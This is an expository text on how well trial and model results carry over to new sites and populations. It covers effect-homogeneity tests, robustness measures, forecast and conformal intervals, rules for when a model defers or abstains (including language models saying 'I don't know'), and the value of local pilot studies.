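
### Comparing sites that already have data

When several sites have run the same trial, analysts can test whether people with the same characteristics gained equally at all of them:

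$$\tau_s(x)=\tau_{s'}(x)\quad\text{for every } x \text{ and every pair of sites } s,s'.$$

*Testing Effect Homogeneity and Confounding in High-Dimensional Experimental and Observational Studies* (Armendariz and Huber, 2026) proposes a test of whether subgroup effects differ between sites, for trials that record many characteristics. The test uses machine learning with a doubly robust correction to estimate the differences, then combines them into one statistic. A planner who applies the result to a new target also assumes that the target differs from the old sites no more than those sites differ from one another.

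Armendariz and Huber point out that a treatment can have equal effects across sites for two reasons. It may not interact with anything unmeasured, in which case its effects should be the same in the target too. Or it may interact with something unmeasured that happens to be equally common at every site. In the earlier example with home computers, the effect among the young could be 10 points in every source town but only 5 in a target where fewer young people have one. Agreement between sites is therefore more reassuring when the sites differ greatly.

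Noise is another reason that failing to reject equality is weak evidence of equality. Suppose the estimated effects at two sites are 10 and 7 points, each with a standard error of 3. The 3-point gap is not significant, but its 95 percent interval runs from about −5 to 11, so the true gap could be larger than either estimate. Reporting this interval is more informative than reporting that the sites did not differ significantly. In one of Armendariz and Huber's simulations, the average effect was twice as large at one site as at the other. The test missed this difference in 21 percent of samples of 500 people, but in almost none of the samples of 2,000.

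Even with a large sample, a test's result can depend on a technical choice. Armendariz and Huber applied their test to 18,189 patients from 31 countries in the International Stroke Trial. Between 32 and 80 percent of patients were dead or dependent after six months, depending on the country. The test was meant to show whether aspirin's effect on this outcome also varied between countries among similar patients. Some kinds of patient were so rare in some countries that a few people would have received very large weights, so the researchers dropped patients whose estimated chance of being in the relevant country and treatment group fell below a cut-off. The test rejected equal effects with a cut-off of 5 percent (p = 0.046) but not with one of 10 percent (p = 0.706), which reduced the effective sample from 15,805 to 9,349. A few heavily weighted patients may have produced the first result,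 or the stricter cut-off may have removed the patients whose effects differed.

Sometimes the target has data on people who chose their own treatment. A test that compares these data with trial data detects both confounding and real differences in effects, and the two can partly cancel out. In the simulations with 500 people, the test detected a real difference 68 percent of the time without confounding and 15 percent of the time with it.

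If nobody in the target has had the treatment yet, a planner can compare only untreated people. Wang and colleagues keep a source trial unless adding its placebo patients worsens predictions for the target's placebo patients by more than a set limit. The default limit is two standard deviations of the prediction error across three parts of the target data, so a small, noisy target sample makes it easier for an unsuitable trial to pass. The method also assumes that trials with similar placebo outcomes have similar treatment effects, and a planner has to judge from other evidence how wrong this assumption might be.

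### How large a shift would overturn the conclusion

A planner can also calculate how large the shift would have to be to change the decision, without assuming its actual size. Someone then has to judge whether a shift that large is plausible.

Andrews and Oster (2019), in *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias*, consider trials whose participants are a self-selected part of the target population. Analysts can estimate the bias that comes from measured characteristics by adjusting for them. If characteristics influence selection only weakly, then

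$$\text{total bias}\approx\Psi\times\text{bias from measured characteristics},\qquad \Psi=1+\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau_i,u_i)}{\mathrm{Cov}(\tau_i,m_i)}.$$

Here $\tau_i$ is the treatment effect for person $i$, while $m_i$ and $u_i$ are the parts of that person's inclination to take part that come from measured and unmeasured characteristics. If the unmeasured reasons for taking part are unrelated to how much people gain, $\Psi$ is 1 and the ordinary adjustment is enough. If the same combination of characteristics drives both participation and gains, $\Psi$ is the variance in gains that all the characteristics explain, divided by the variance that the measured ones explain. For example, if all the characteristics explain 30 percent of the variance in gains and the measured ones explain 10 percent, $\Psi$ is 3.

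Their example is a trial of working from home at a Chinese call centre, where about half of the workers volunteered and a lottery then chose among the eligible volunteers. Working from home raised job performance by 0.271 on the study's scale. Volunteers had longer commutes than the workforce as a whole and were more likely to have children. Adjusting for eight such characteristics raises the estimate for all eligible workers to 0.289. With $\Psi=3$ it would be about 0.325. The effect would be zero only if $\Psi$ were −14.7, meaning that unmeasured characteristics biased the result almost 16 times as strongly as the measured ones, in the opposite direction.

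Andrews and Oster find this reassuring because commuting time and children are probably important reasons for volunteering. That argument matters more than the size of the $\Psi$ needed to overturn the result. If the firm had recorded only workers' star signs, the adjustment would have been close to zero and the required $\Psi$ enormous, even though the analysts would have known nothing useful about who volunteered.

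In *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, Spini (2021) calculates the smallest change in the mix of measured characteristics that would overturn a claim. Suppose a course raises young people's scores by 10 points and lowers old people's by 5. In a source where 70 percent of people are young, the average effect is 5.5 points. It reaches zero when the young make up $5/(10+5)$, or a third, of the population. The claim that the course helps on average therefore holds in any target where more than a third of people are young.

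With many characteristics, the mix can change in many ways, so the method needs a measure of distance. Spini uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two populations have the same mix and grows as they become easier to tell apart. If $P(x)$ is the share of each kind of person in the source and $Q(x)$ the share in a possible target, the smallest shift that removes a positive average effect is

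$$\delta^*=\min_Q\sum_x Q(x)\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x Q(x)\,\tau(x)\le 0.$$

The solution multiplies the share of each kind of person by a factor proportional to $e^{-\lambda\tau(x)}$. This moves weight towards the people who gain least, and $\lambda$ is just large enough to reduce the average effect to zero. For the course, $\delta^*$ is 0.285.

Spini applies this to a 2008 lottery in Oregon that gave uninsured low-income adults the option to enrol in public health insurance. Winning lowered the chance of having out-of-pocket medical expenses by 5.8 percentage points, and $\delta^*$ for this result is 0.327. Spini used census data to calculate the distance between the lottery's participants and the people who would be eligible in each state, based on race, sex, age, education and urban residence. The distance is below 0.327 for twenty-four states. But the census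 data don't include smoking, which the experiment used as a proxy for health. If smoking adds as much distance as the other five characteristics together, only Oregon, Colorado and Washington are still below 0.327.

The estimate of 0.327 used in these comparisons has a standard error of 0.102. Spini recommends focusing on the lower confidence limit, since overestimating $\delta^*$ makes a result look more robust than it is. The one-sided 95 percent limit is about 0.16, and only the same three states are closer than that, even if smoking adds nothing to the distance. The result for prescriptions is much more fragile, with a $\delta^*$ of 0.054. No state is that close, not even Oregon. The effect on prescriptions could still hold elsewhere, because a state's population may differ in a direction that makes the effect larger.

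Analysts can look for the subpopulation of a given size with the lowest average gain, instead of measuring distance. Spini credits this approach to Jeong and Namkoong (2020). In the course example, the old people (30 percent of the source) and some of the young (another 15 percent) together have an average gain of zero. The course therefore helps on average in any subpopulation that makes up more than 45 percent of the source. A planner may find this 45 percent threshold easier to interpret than a divergence of 0.285.

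Both calculations assume no conditional shift. A state with the same people as the Oregon lottery but free clinics in every town would have a distance of zero, even though insurance might save people much less money there.

### Forecast intervals from held-out environments

Where there are data from many environments, errors in past transfers can indicate how large the next one might be. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use them to build intervals with a guaranteed success rate:

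1. Collect a sample from each of $n$ environments.
2. Fit a model in one environment and record its error in another. Do this for every ordered pair.
3. Sort the errors. The forecast interval for the error in a new environment runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The added assumption is that all the environments, including the target, are independent draws from one population of environments. With 44 environments there are $44\times43=1{,}892$ ordered pairs, and including the target makes it $45\times44=1{,}980$. Under the assumption, the transfer that the planner cares about is equally likely to be any of the 1,980. At least 90 percent of the 1,892 known errors lie inside the interval, so at least 86 percent of all 1,980 do. In general, if the model is trained on $r$ environments and the interval runs from the $1-q$ to the $q$ quantile,

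$$P(\text{error lies in the interval})\ge(2q-1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+1}.$$

This method works for any distribution, unlike the hierarchical-model forecasts in the section on variation across sites, which assumed that true effects follow a normal distribution. It also works for errors in predicted outcomes as well as predicted effects. However, the guarantee is weak when there are few environments. With five, even an interval that spans every known error has a guarantee of only 67 percent. A 95 percent guarantee requires at least 39 environments, and few programmes have been tried in that many places. The guarantee is also an average over possible sources and targets, so it can be too optimistic for a particular pair.

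Andrews and colleagues used the method to compare economic theories of choice under risk with "black boxes", general-purpose algorithms that have no built-in theory of choice. The economic theories were expected utility and cumulative prospect theory, and the black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression. The models predicted what sure amount of money people consider as good as a given gamble, using data from 44 groups of people in 14 papers.

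When the models were tested within a single group, each black box predicted better than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups, though prospect theory's error was on average only 1.06 times the random forest's. When the models were transferred to other groups, the 86 percent intervals for their errors overlapped, but the upper ends were about twice as high for the black boxes. A user who chose the model that predicted best within one group would therefore usually have chosen one with a higher risk of a large error in other groups.

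The black boxes seem to have done worse because the gambles changed, rather than because the people did. Andrews and colleagues compared the models on data from 30 countries, where nearly all the samples used the same 28 gambles. If the black boxes had learned quirks of one group that didn't apply to others, they should have done worse here too, but the intervals for the prediction errors were practically the same for all the models. When they instead trained the models on one gamble and tested them on another, the theories did much better.

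The main problem was covariate shift with poor overlap, meaning that many of the new gambles were unlike those used for training. Suppose people value an even chance of \$10 or nothing at \$3. A decision tree trained on this gamble alone predicts \$3 for every gamble, even one that pays \$20 with a 10 percent chance and \$10 otherwise. Expected utility theory can use the first gamble to predict the value of the second, which it puts at a little under \$11. The random forest did worst after training on any of three groups whose gambles all had the same two prizes. Its error was then on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times after training on other groups.

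These findings suggest checking whether the target's cases resemble the training data before choosing a flexible model. They don't show that theories always transfer better. The gap narrowed when the models trained on three groups instead of one, and a theory that is wrong about how cases relate would extrapolate badly.

Andrews and colleagues also relax the assumption that the target comes from the same population as the earlier environments. They cite Allcott's finding that the first Opower sites were unrepresentative. Let $\Gamma$ limit how much more or less likely any kind of environment is among possible targets than among the earlier sites. The interval then uses the least favourable weights that $\Gamma$ allows, and the guarantee becomes

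$$(2q-1)\,\frac{n-r}{n+\Gamma^2}.$$

With 44 environments and $\Gamma=2$, the guarantee falls from 86 to 81 percent even though the interval gets wider. The upper end of the interval was lower for prospect theory than for the random forest at every value of $\Gamma$, so the comparison between them doesn't depend on choosing the right $\Gamma$. But the size of the interval does depend on $\Gamma$, which can't be estimated from the earlier sites' data. No finite $\Gamma$ covers a kind of environment that could never have been among the earlier sites.

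### Using the measured shift to bound the unmeasured one

A planner with one trial and a list of people in the target cannot build forecast intervals from many sites. Jin and colleagues propose using the covariate shift, which this planner can measure, to predict how large the conditional shift might be.

They first adjust the source result to the target's characteristics, as in the earlier section on transport. Call the adjusted forecast $\hat\theta_w$. They then measure both shifts in standard deviations:

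$$t_X=\sqrt{\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left(\frac{\bar X_\ell^{\text{target}}-\bar X_\ell^{\text{source}}}{\mathrm{sd}(X_\ell)}\right)^2},\qquad t_{Y\mid X}=\frac{\theta_{\text{target}}-\hat\theta_w}{s}.$$

$L$ is the number of measured characteristics, so $t_X$ is a kind of average gap between the two populations. The number $s$ is a standard deviation from the source data. It describes how much individuals' contributions to the estimated effect vary for reasons that the characteristics don't explain. Nobody can calculate $t_{Y\mid X}$ in advance because $\theta_{\text{target}}$ is the unknown result. The added assumption is that $|t_{Y\mid X}|\le t_X$, which gives the interval

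$$\hat\theta_w\pm t_X\,s.$$

Suppose the adjusted forecast for the course is 4.4 points and $s$ is 20. If the target differs from the source by 0.1 standard deviations in age and 0.2 in education, $t_X$ is 0.16 and the interval runs from 1.2 to 7.6 points. If both gaps were three times as large, the interval would run from about −5 to 14 points.

Jin and colleagues tested this on 680 studies from two large replication projects in psychology, Many Labs 1 and the Pipeline project. Each study was one experiment repeated at one site, and together they covered 25 hypotheses and 65 sites. For every hypothesis, they used each site's data to forecast the result at every other site that had tested it, then counted how often the 95 percent intervals contained the actual result.

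| Interval | Assumption about the target | How often it contained the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Same as the source | Too rarely |
| Adjusted for characteristics | Covariate shift only | Too rarely, and sometimes less often than unadjusted |
| Jin and colleagues | Conditional shift no larger than covariate shift | About 95 percent or more for most hypotheses |
| Worst case | Conditional shift within a fixed distance | At least 95 percent, but with much wider intervals |

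Adjusting for characteristics could make an interval less reliable, because the adjustment often brought the forecast no closer to the truth and the interval understated the remaining uncertainty. The worst-case intervals were wide because they allow for the most harmful shift of a given size, which rarely happens by accident. The researchers also needed data to set that size, which a planner may not have.

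The pattern is compatible with two earlier findings that seem to contradict it. Lu and colleagues found that measured characteristics explained under 10 percent of the variation between welfare-to-work sites, and Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift caused most large losses of accuracy. Those studies measured how much each shift contributed to the error, whereas Jin and colleagues first divide each shift by a standard deviation. If age and education explain little about how people respond, even a large shift in them barely changes the forecast. Everything else then explains most of the variation, so a smaller shift in it can change the forecast much more, and $s$ in the interval is large.

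Jin and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which sites differ through many small, random changes. These changes affect measured and unmeasured characteristics alike, so the size of the measured gap indicates how large the unmeasured one is likely to be. The standardised conditional shift tends to be smaller because some of the variation in the data comes from the random assignment of treatment, which works the same way at every site.

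This model suits replication projects, where laboratories copy the same procedure as closely as they can and differ mainly by accident. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to such settings. They exclude cases like a study of university students followed by one that recruits only middle-aged people, where the shift is deliberate and concentrated in one characteristic. The pattern also depends on how they measure the shifts. With the other measures they tried, either the pattern did not appear or the intervals were much wider.

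Analysts who have results from other experiments at the same sites can replace the assumed limit with the ratios of conditional to covariate shift found in those experiments. In the two projects, intervals calculated this way contained close to 95 percent of results and were much narrower than the worst-case intervals. The method still assumes that the new experiment behaves like the old ones.

The method's weakness is clearest in the two towns at the start of this section. If their residents had matched the source exactly, $t_X$ would have been close to zero, and the interval would have been very narrow in both towns, including the one where the course did harm. A match on measured characteristics is reassuring only if the sites are also alike in whatever those characteristics don't reflect, such as the local economy.

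### Which method to use

The methods need different data, and they fail in different ways when the target is unlike every earlier environment.

| Method | Data needed from the target | Data needed elsewhere | In a target unlike all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing equality across sites | None, or untreated outcomes | Trials at two or more sites | Earlier agreement is falsely reassuring |
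| Andrews and Oster | Averages of characteristics | One trial of people from the target population | The approximation breaks down |
| Spini | None for $\delta^*$, characteristics to interpret it | One trial | Warns if the measured mix of people differs, but not if only conditions differ |
| Forecast intervals | None | Outcomes from many environments | The interval can be too narrow, with no warning |
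| Jin and colleagues | Characteristics | One trial | The interval widens if measured characteristics differ, but not if only conditions differ |

Forecast intervals seem the best choice when there are dozens of past environments and no reason to think the target is unusual, because they account for the kinds of conditional shift that occurred across those environments. When there is only one trial, the method of Jin and colleagues allows for some conditional shift, unlike Spini's. But it has been tested only on psychology experiments with closely matched procedures, so its stated 95 percent coverage may not hold for a jobs programme or a hospital.

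The CET job-training programme shows how much the choice of method can matter. Measures that compare trainees' characteristics would have given some warning about the sites that copied it, but would not have reflected changes in the economy or in nearby courses. A forecast interval built from all the sites in the two earlier experiments would probably have included small gains, since only San Jose had large ones. That warning would have been more useful, but it required treating programmes run by different organisations as draws from one population.

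## When a model should defer on an individual case

A caseworker needs more than an interval for the average effect in a town to decide what to do about one applicant. A model that does well on average may be nearly always right about some kinds of case and little better than guessing about others, so it can make sense to act on some of its predictions and defer on the rest.

### The basic rule

Suppose that acting on a wrong prediction costs $L$, deferring costs $c$, and the prediction is wrong with probability $p$. The expected loss from acting is $pL$, so it is better to defer when

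$$pL>c,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{c}{L}.$$

If an error is ten times as bad as a referral to a specialist, the model should defer whenever the chance of error exceeds 10 percent. According to *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025), C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970.

The rule needs a value of $p$ that is correct where the model is used. Suppose a model reports a 5 percent chance of error for a patient at a new hospital, where such predictions are actually wrong 15 percent of the time. The expected loss from acting appears to be 0.5, which is less than the loss of 1 from referral, so the model acts. The true expected loss is 1.5. The deferral rule therefore has to carry over to the new hospital too, and it can fail at the same time as the predictions.

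Covariate shift alone can cause this. Suppose the patients with a reported 5 percent chance of error are a mixture of young people, for whom the model is wrong 2 percent of the time, and old people, for whom it is wrong 20 percent of the time. If a sixth of them are old, the average is 5 percent, as reported, but if 72 percent are old at the new hospital, the average there is about 15 percent. Recalculating the error rate for the new mix of patients would fix this. But if the model has become less accurate within either age group, nobody can tell without outcomes from the new hospital.

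### Language models that should say "I don't know"

A chatbot can likewise either answer a question or say that it doesn't know. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that most tests reward guessing, because a wrong answer scores no worse than saying "I don't know". They develop the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

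Kalai and colleagues propose stating a threshold $t$ in the prompt. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention $t$, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds $t$. This is Chow's rule with a loss of 1 for an error and $1-t$ for a deferral. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more as $t$ rose, but that at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than a model that never answers.

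Moon tested 12 versions of small open models and found that they barely followed the threshold $t$. Telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised their average abstention rate from 20 to 91 percent at $t=0.75$. With that instruction in place, raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A high abstention rate is therefore not evidence that a model is weighing its chance of error against the stated costs.

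Moon also tried applying the threshold outside the model, in four steps:

1. Make the model answer every question.
2. Ask it whether its own answer is correct, and record how strongly it favours "yes".
3. Use questions with known answers to convert this signal into a probability of being right.
4. Keep the answer only if the probability exceeds $t$.

When the questions used for step 3 came from the same mix as the test questions, a threshold of 0.75 kept 17 percent of answers, and 82 percent of those were right. Moon then calibrated the probabilities on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and applied them to another, PopQA. The method kept 29 percent of answers and scored worse than never answering, so fewer than three quarters of the answers it kept were right. When calibrated on PopQA and applied to TriviaQA, the method was too cautious. This is the hospital problem in a real system, although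 the models were small and the questions short.

Training a model to abstain may not solve the problem either. One of Moon's trained models answered 1 percent of questions at $t=0.75$, but over 90 percent when the prompt also included "Keep your reply to a few words." *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that trained abstention generalises poorly across subjects and that further training can erode it.

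A model's ability to abstain in one setting is also a poor guide to its ability in another. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested models on many kinds of question that they should have declined. The models declined nearly all of these questions in one dataset and almost none in another, MediQ. Larger models were no better at abstaining, and models that answered more questions correctly did not always abstain better. Those models are now old, but *PhantomBench* (2026) describes the same failure as persisting across model sizes and families.

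Without instructions, a model may use a confidence threshold that is wrong for the task. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimates that Google's Gemma 27B tends to abstain only when its confidence is below about 39 percent. By Chow's rule, that threshold is sensible only if abstaining is about 61 percent as bad as making an error. In the referral example, where abstaining is 10 percent as bad, the model should answer only when it is at least 90 percent sure.

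### Intervals that allow for covariate shift

*Conformal prediction* avoids relying on a model's own estimate of its error. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Train any model on one part of the source data.
2. Use it to predict outcomes in another part, the calibration data, and record the size of each error.
3. Find the error size that 90 percent of these errors don't exceed, with a small correction for the limited sample.
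4. For a new case, report the prediction plus or minus that amount.

If the new case comes from the same population as the calibration data, the interval contains the true outcome with at least 90 percent probability, however bad the model is.

Covariate shift breaks this guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains why with an example of two groups, one easier to predict than the other. Suppose that errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 points for young people and between 0 and 40 for old people. In a source where 80 percent of people are young, an interval of ±20 points contains 90 percent of outcomes. In a target where only 20 percent are young, the same interval contains 60 percent.

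Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) restore the guarantee in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* by reweighting the calibration errors to match the target's mix of cases. In the example, this widens the interval to ±35 points, which contains 90 percent of the target's outcomes. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90 percent intervals contained 90.2 percent of outcomes without a shift and 82.2 percent with one. Weighting raised the second figure to 90.8 percent, but coverage varied more between trials because reweighting reduces the effective sample size.

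The new case also gets a weight, and its unknown error counts as infinitely large. If the case is so unlike the source data that it makes up more than 10 percent of the total weight, the 90 percent interval is infinite, which is a clear signal to defer.

The guarantee requires overlap, the correct weights and no conditional shift. If errors for old people in the target actually range up to 70 points, the ±35 interval contains only 60 percent of outcomes, the same as without weighting. *KMM-CP* (2026) suggests that many scientific settings have only covariate shift. This seems optimistic for tabular data about people, since Liu and colleagues found that conditional shift caused most of the large losses of accuracy.

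Even a valid guarantee is an average over all cases. In the source, the ±20 interval contains 90 percent of outcomes overall, including all of young people's but only half of old people's. A doctor who treats mostly old patients would be wrong to read it as a 90 percent interval for each of them.

### Treatment recommendations

It is harder to know when to defer on a treatment recommendation, because nobody observes what would have happened to the same patient under the other treatment. A system that learns from hospital records can be unsure about a patient for several reasons:

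- Doctors may nearly always treat such patients the same way, so there are no data on the alternative. This is a lack of overlap between treatments, which random assignment prevents in a trial.
- There may be few similar patients, or their outcomes may vary a lot. This is statistical uncertainty.
- Doctors may have chosen treatments using something the records leave out, such as how frail a patient looked. This is hidden confounding.

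Collecting more records of the same kind reduces statistical uncertainty but not hidden confounding. Suppose the estimated benefit for a patient is 3 points, with a statistical interval from 1 to 5. If hidden confounding could bias the estimate by up to 2 points either way, the interval widens to between −1 and 7, so the treatment might do harm. Even with unlimited data, if the estimate stayed at 3, hidden confounding alone would leave an interval from 1 to 5.

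*Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020) is an early study of when to withhold such recommendations. Jesson, Shalit and colleagues make many slightly different versions of a neural network and defer when the versions disagree about the treatment effect. They point out that predicting how patients would respond to a treatment that patients like them never receive is a case of covariate shift, since the model for that treatment was trained on no one like them. Disagreement between the versions can therefore detect both unfamiliar patients and missing treatments.

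The usual alternative was to drop patients whose estimated chance of treatment was close to 0 or 1, but this can discard the wrong people. In one test with images of handwritten digits, half the images were nines, and only one in nine of those was treated. A cut-off on the chance of treatment would start to drop nines, even though the data included more treated nines than treated images of nearly any other digit.

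In another test, Jesson and colleagues trained models on data about infants with married mothers, then tested them on infants with married and unmarried mothers. The outcomes were simulated, so the true effects were known. Each deferral method withheld half of the recommendations. Across six kinds of model, the typical error in the remaining effect estimates was 1.2 to 1.8 with deferral by disagreement and 2.0 to 2.7 with deferral by the chance of treatment, which was hardly better than deferring at random. But deferral by disagreement assumes no hidden confounding. It also can't detect conditional shift, because networks trained on the same outdated data can all give the same wrong answer.

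Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025), in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*, take all three sources of doubt into account. They defer if a patient's chance of treatment is extreme, or if an interval that allows for both statistical uncertainty and hidden confounding includes zero. They applied this to hospital patients with heart failure who had developed a kidney injury, for whom doctors must decide whether to lower the dose of diuretics. An overlap screen removed some of the 530 test patients, and the uncertainty rule then deferred 139 of the 481 who remained. (Elsewhere the paper gives 461 as the number who passed the screen.)

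Those 139 deferrals came only from possible hidden confounding, because the researchers used a single statistical estimate for each patient instead of an interval. They allowed for a small amount of confounding, enough to change a patient's odds of getting a given treatment by roughly 10 percent, but even that left the better treatment unclear for about 30 percent of the patients.

Their main results come from models that skip this second step and defer only for lack of overlap. They estimate that the best two would have raised average kidney recovery from 22 percent to between 41 and 46 percent. Lowering the dose for everyone would have done about as well, within the margin of error, though it seemed to put more patients back in hospital with heart failure. The estimates also assume that doctors would treat deferred patients exactly as they had before, so the value of the same system at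 another hospital would depend on what the doctors there do.

Deferring whenever an interval includes zero also differs from Chow's rule. If a patient's estimated benefit is 3 points and the interval runs from −1 to 7, treatment may still be the best choice, unless the doctor is likely to choose better. Gutman and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may not make the best use of the model and the doctor together.

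### Learning a policy that can abstain

Sawarni and colleagues build the value of deferring into the learning itself. Their policy assigns each person to treatment, to no treatment, or to neither. When it abstains, it earns the average of the person's two potential outcomes plus a small bonus $b$. Choosing the better option earns that same average plus $|\tau(x)|/2$, so abstaining is better when

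$$|\tau(x)|<2b.$$

The policy doesn't have to estimate $\tau(x)$. The algorithm uses half the data to find the best simple rule, such as a short decision tree, along with every other rule that does nearly as well. For each of these other rules, it makes a version that abstains wherever the rule disagrees with the best one, then uses the other half of the data to choose among these versions. A person whom one good rule would treat and another would not is a natural candidate for deferral.

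When the model abstains, a planner can use whatever the organisation does now, and adopt the resulting policy only if held-out data show that it is better. In simulations, this procedure led to a worse policy no more than 5 percent of the time. That protection applies to the environment that supplied the data, so a planner elsewhere would need local data for the final test.

Abstaining can also protect against a small conditional shift. Suppose outcomes among people with the same characteristics may have shifted by up to $\alpha$ since the data were collected, in whatever way does the most harm. Committing to one option exposes a person to the full $\alpha$, while tossing a coin to choose between them halves the expected loss. Sawarni and colleagues show that the best worst-case policy abstains with a bonus of $\alpha/2$, and so tosses a coin whenever $|\tau(x)|<\alpha$. For the course that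 adds 10 points for young people and 2 for old people, if the shift could be as large as 3 points, this policy recommends the course to the young and abstains for the old. The planner still has to choose $\alpha$ and can't learn it from the source data.

### Deferring to a person

So far, the cost of deferring has been a fixed number, as if the specialist were always right. If the person who takes over is wrong with probability $h$, deferring costs $c+hL$, and it is worthwhile only when

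$$p-h>\frac{c}{L}.$$

With the same costs as before, the model should defer only if the person's error rate is at least 10 points lower than its own. *Learning to defer* means training a system to make this comparison. The system scores each case by how likely the person is to be right where the model is wrong, and passes those above a cut-off to the person.

The system must therefore predict two error rates, the model's and the doctors', and both can change in a new environment. Suppose the model is wrong on 15 percent of a certain kind of case and specialists at the source hospital on 3 percent. Deferring gives a loss of $1+0.3=1.3$, less than the 1.5 from acting. If the target hospital has only general doctors, who are wrong 12 percent of the time, the loss from deferring rises to 2.2, but a system trained at the source would still defer on these cases. A system trained elsewhere could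 also defer too rarely, since local doctors may know things about their patients that make them more accurate than the model. Frequent deferral could itself raise $h$ if it leaves the doctors with less time for each case.

### Measuring whether deferral helped

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, define deferral as the treatment and the correctness of the final prediction as the outcome. If the model's predictions for the deferred cases are available, both potential outcomes are known for those cases, and the effect of deferring is the human's accuracy minus the model's.

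Suppose a system defers 100 of 1,000 cases to a human, who gets 90 of them right. The model would have got 70. Deferring raises accuracy by 20 percentage points on those cases but by only 2 points overall, so someone who looked only at the overall figure might conclude that the human's time was wasted.

If nobody kept the model's predictions for the deferred cases, analysts can compare cases just above the cut-off, which went to the human, with cases just below it, which stayed with the model. These cases should be similar, so a jump in accuracy at the cut-off estimates the effect of deferring cases near it. If the human does better there by more than $c/L$, the system should defer more often. This method needs a lot of data, and many of its results on real datasets were not statistically significant.

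Palomba and colleagues tested seven deferring systems and report the most accurate one for each dataset. When the system deferred 10 percent of social media posts in a hate-speech dataset, humans were 30 points more accurate than the model on those posts. On chest X-rays, the difference was 21 points with 20 percent deferred. On photographs of galaxies, deferring more than 30 percent of cases reduced accuracy because the model was generally better than the humans. The researchers split each dataset at random, so their results don't show what happens when the cases or the humans change.

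### Who is left without a prediction

A system can look better than it is if its accuracy is measured only on the cases it chooses to answer. *SIFT* (2026) describes a tool that checks the written reasoning of AI models. The tool abstained on 51 percent of cases, and did so more often when the reasoning was long, led to a wrong answer, or came from a different language or model than expected. The cases it answered were therefore easier than average. It would also answer less often in unfamiliar conditions, where its users might most need help.

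The same can happen to groups of people. Suppose a model defers on 5 percent of 900 patients from a majority group and on 60 percent of 100 patients from a minority that was rare in the training data. The overall deferral rate is only 10.5 percent, but most of the minority patients get no benefit from the model. If deferred patients face a long wait for a specialist, a rule meant to protect the minority leaves them worse off than everyone else. Gutman and colleagues recommend checking which patients a system defers on, particularly whether it under-serves vulnerable groups.

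Groups can also gain unequally from deferral. In the X-ray data, deferring raised accuracy by up to 26 points for men, while the estimated gains for women were smaller and not statistically significant. Palomba and colleagues conclude that deferral benefits men but not women. Showing that the effects differ would require an interaction test, which would be worth running before using such a system.

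Requiring the same deferral rate for every group would not solve the problem, because it would force the model to act on minority patients even where its chance of error is above the threshold. If the model defers because it has seen too few of these patients, training data from more of them would help. If the cause is hidden confounding, a better default, such as a shorter wait for the specialist, may do more good.

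## When to study the new environment first

A model can defer on individual patients, but sometimes the uncertainty is about the whole environment, such as a city where the forecast effect of a programme ranges from harm to a large benefit. The planner can rely on evidence from elsewhere or pay for a local study first. A study takes time and money, so it is worth doing only if it might change the decision.

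### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a city is considering a \$1,000-per-person course for 2,000 people. If the course works as it did elsewhere, each trainee gains \$1,500, for a total net benefit of \$1 million. If it doesn't work, the city loses \$2 million. The planner estimates an 80 percent chance that it works. That estimate should reflect how much effects have varied across sites, not just the confidence interval from the source trial. The expected net benefit of going ahead is $0.8\times1-0.2\times2=0.4$ million dollars.

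A perfect pilot would be worth \$400,000, because it would avoid the \$2 million loss in the 20 percent of cases where the course fails. Suppose an actual pilot gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. If the city runs the course only after a good result, the expected net benefit is $0.8\times0.9\times1-0.2\times0.1\times2=0.68$ million dollars, so the pilot is worth up to \$280,000. This value can change a lot:

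- If the planner starts out 95 percent sure, the chance that the course works is still 68 percent after a bad result, and going ahead is still slightly better than not. No result would change the decision, so the pilot is worth nothing.
- For a course with 20,000 places, the pilot is worth \$2.8 million, although it needn't cost any more.
- If a fifth of the 2,000 people miss the course while the city waits for the result, the value falls from \$280,000 to \$144,000.

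### A rule for commissioning an experiment

Dehejia and colleagues propose a simpler rule:

1. Choose a threshold $c^*$, the smallest effect that would justify the programme.
2. Use the existing studies to forecast the effect in the target, with a 95 percent prediction interval.
3. If the whole interval lies on one side of $c^*$, decide on the existing evidence. If the interval contains $c^*$, run an experiment in the target.

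Opower's energy reports were forecast to save 1.3 percent at a new site, with a range of roughly 0.5 to 2.1 percent. A utility that needs to save 0.3 percent to cover its costs could go ahead, but one that needs to save 1 percent should run its own trial.

Doing more studies elsewhere doesn't always remove the need for a local one, because it doesn't reduce the variation between places. When Dehejia and colleagues applied the rule with a threshold of zero to their natural experiment on family size, it still called for new experiments after more than 100 samples.

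The rule's main weakness is that it doesn't account for the stakes. If the chance of success were 80 percent, the rule would call for an experiment whether the city planned to train 20 people or 20,000. It also assumes that the new experiment would be large enough to settle the question.

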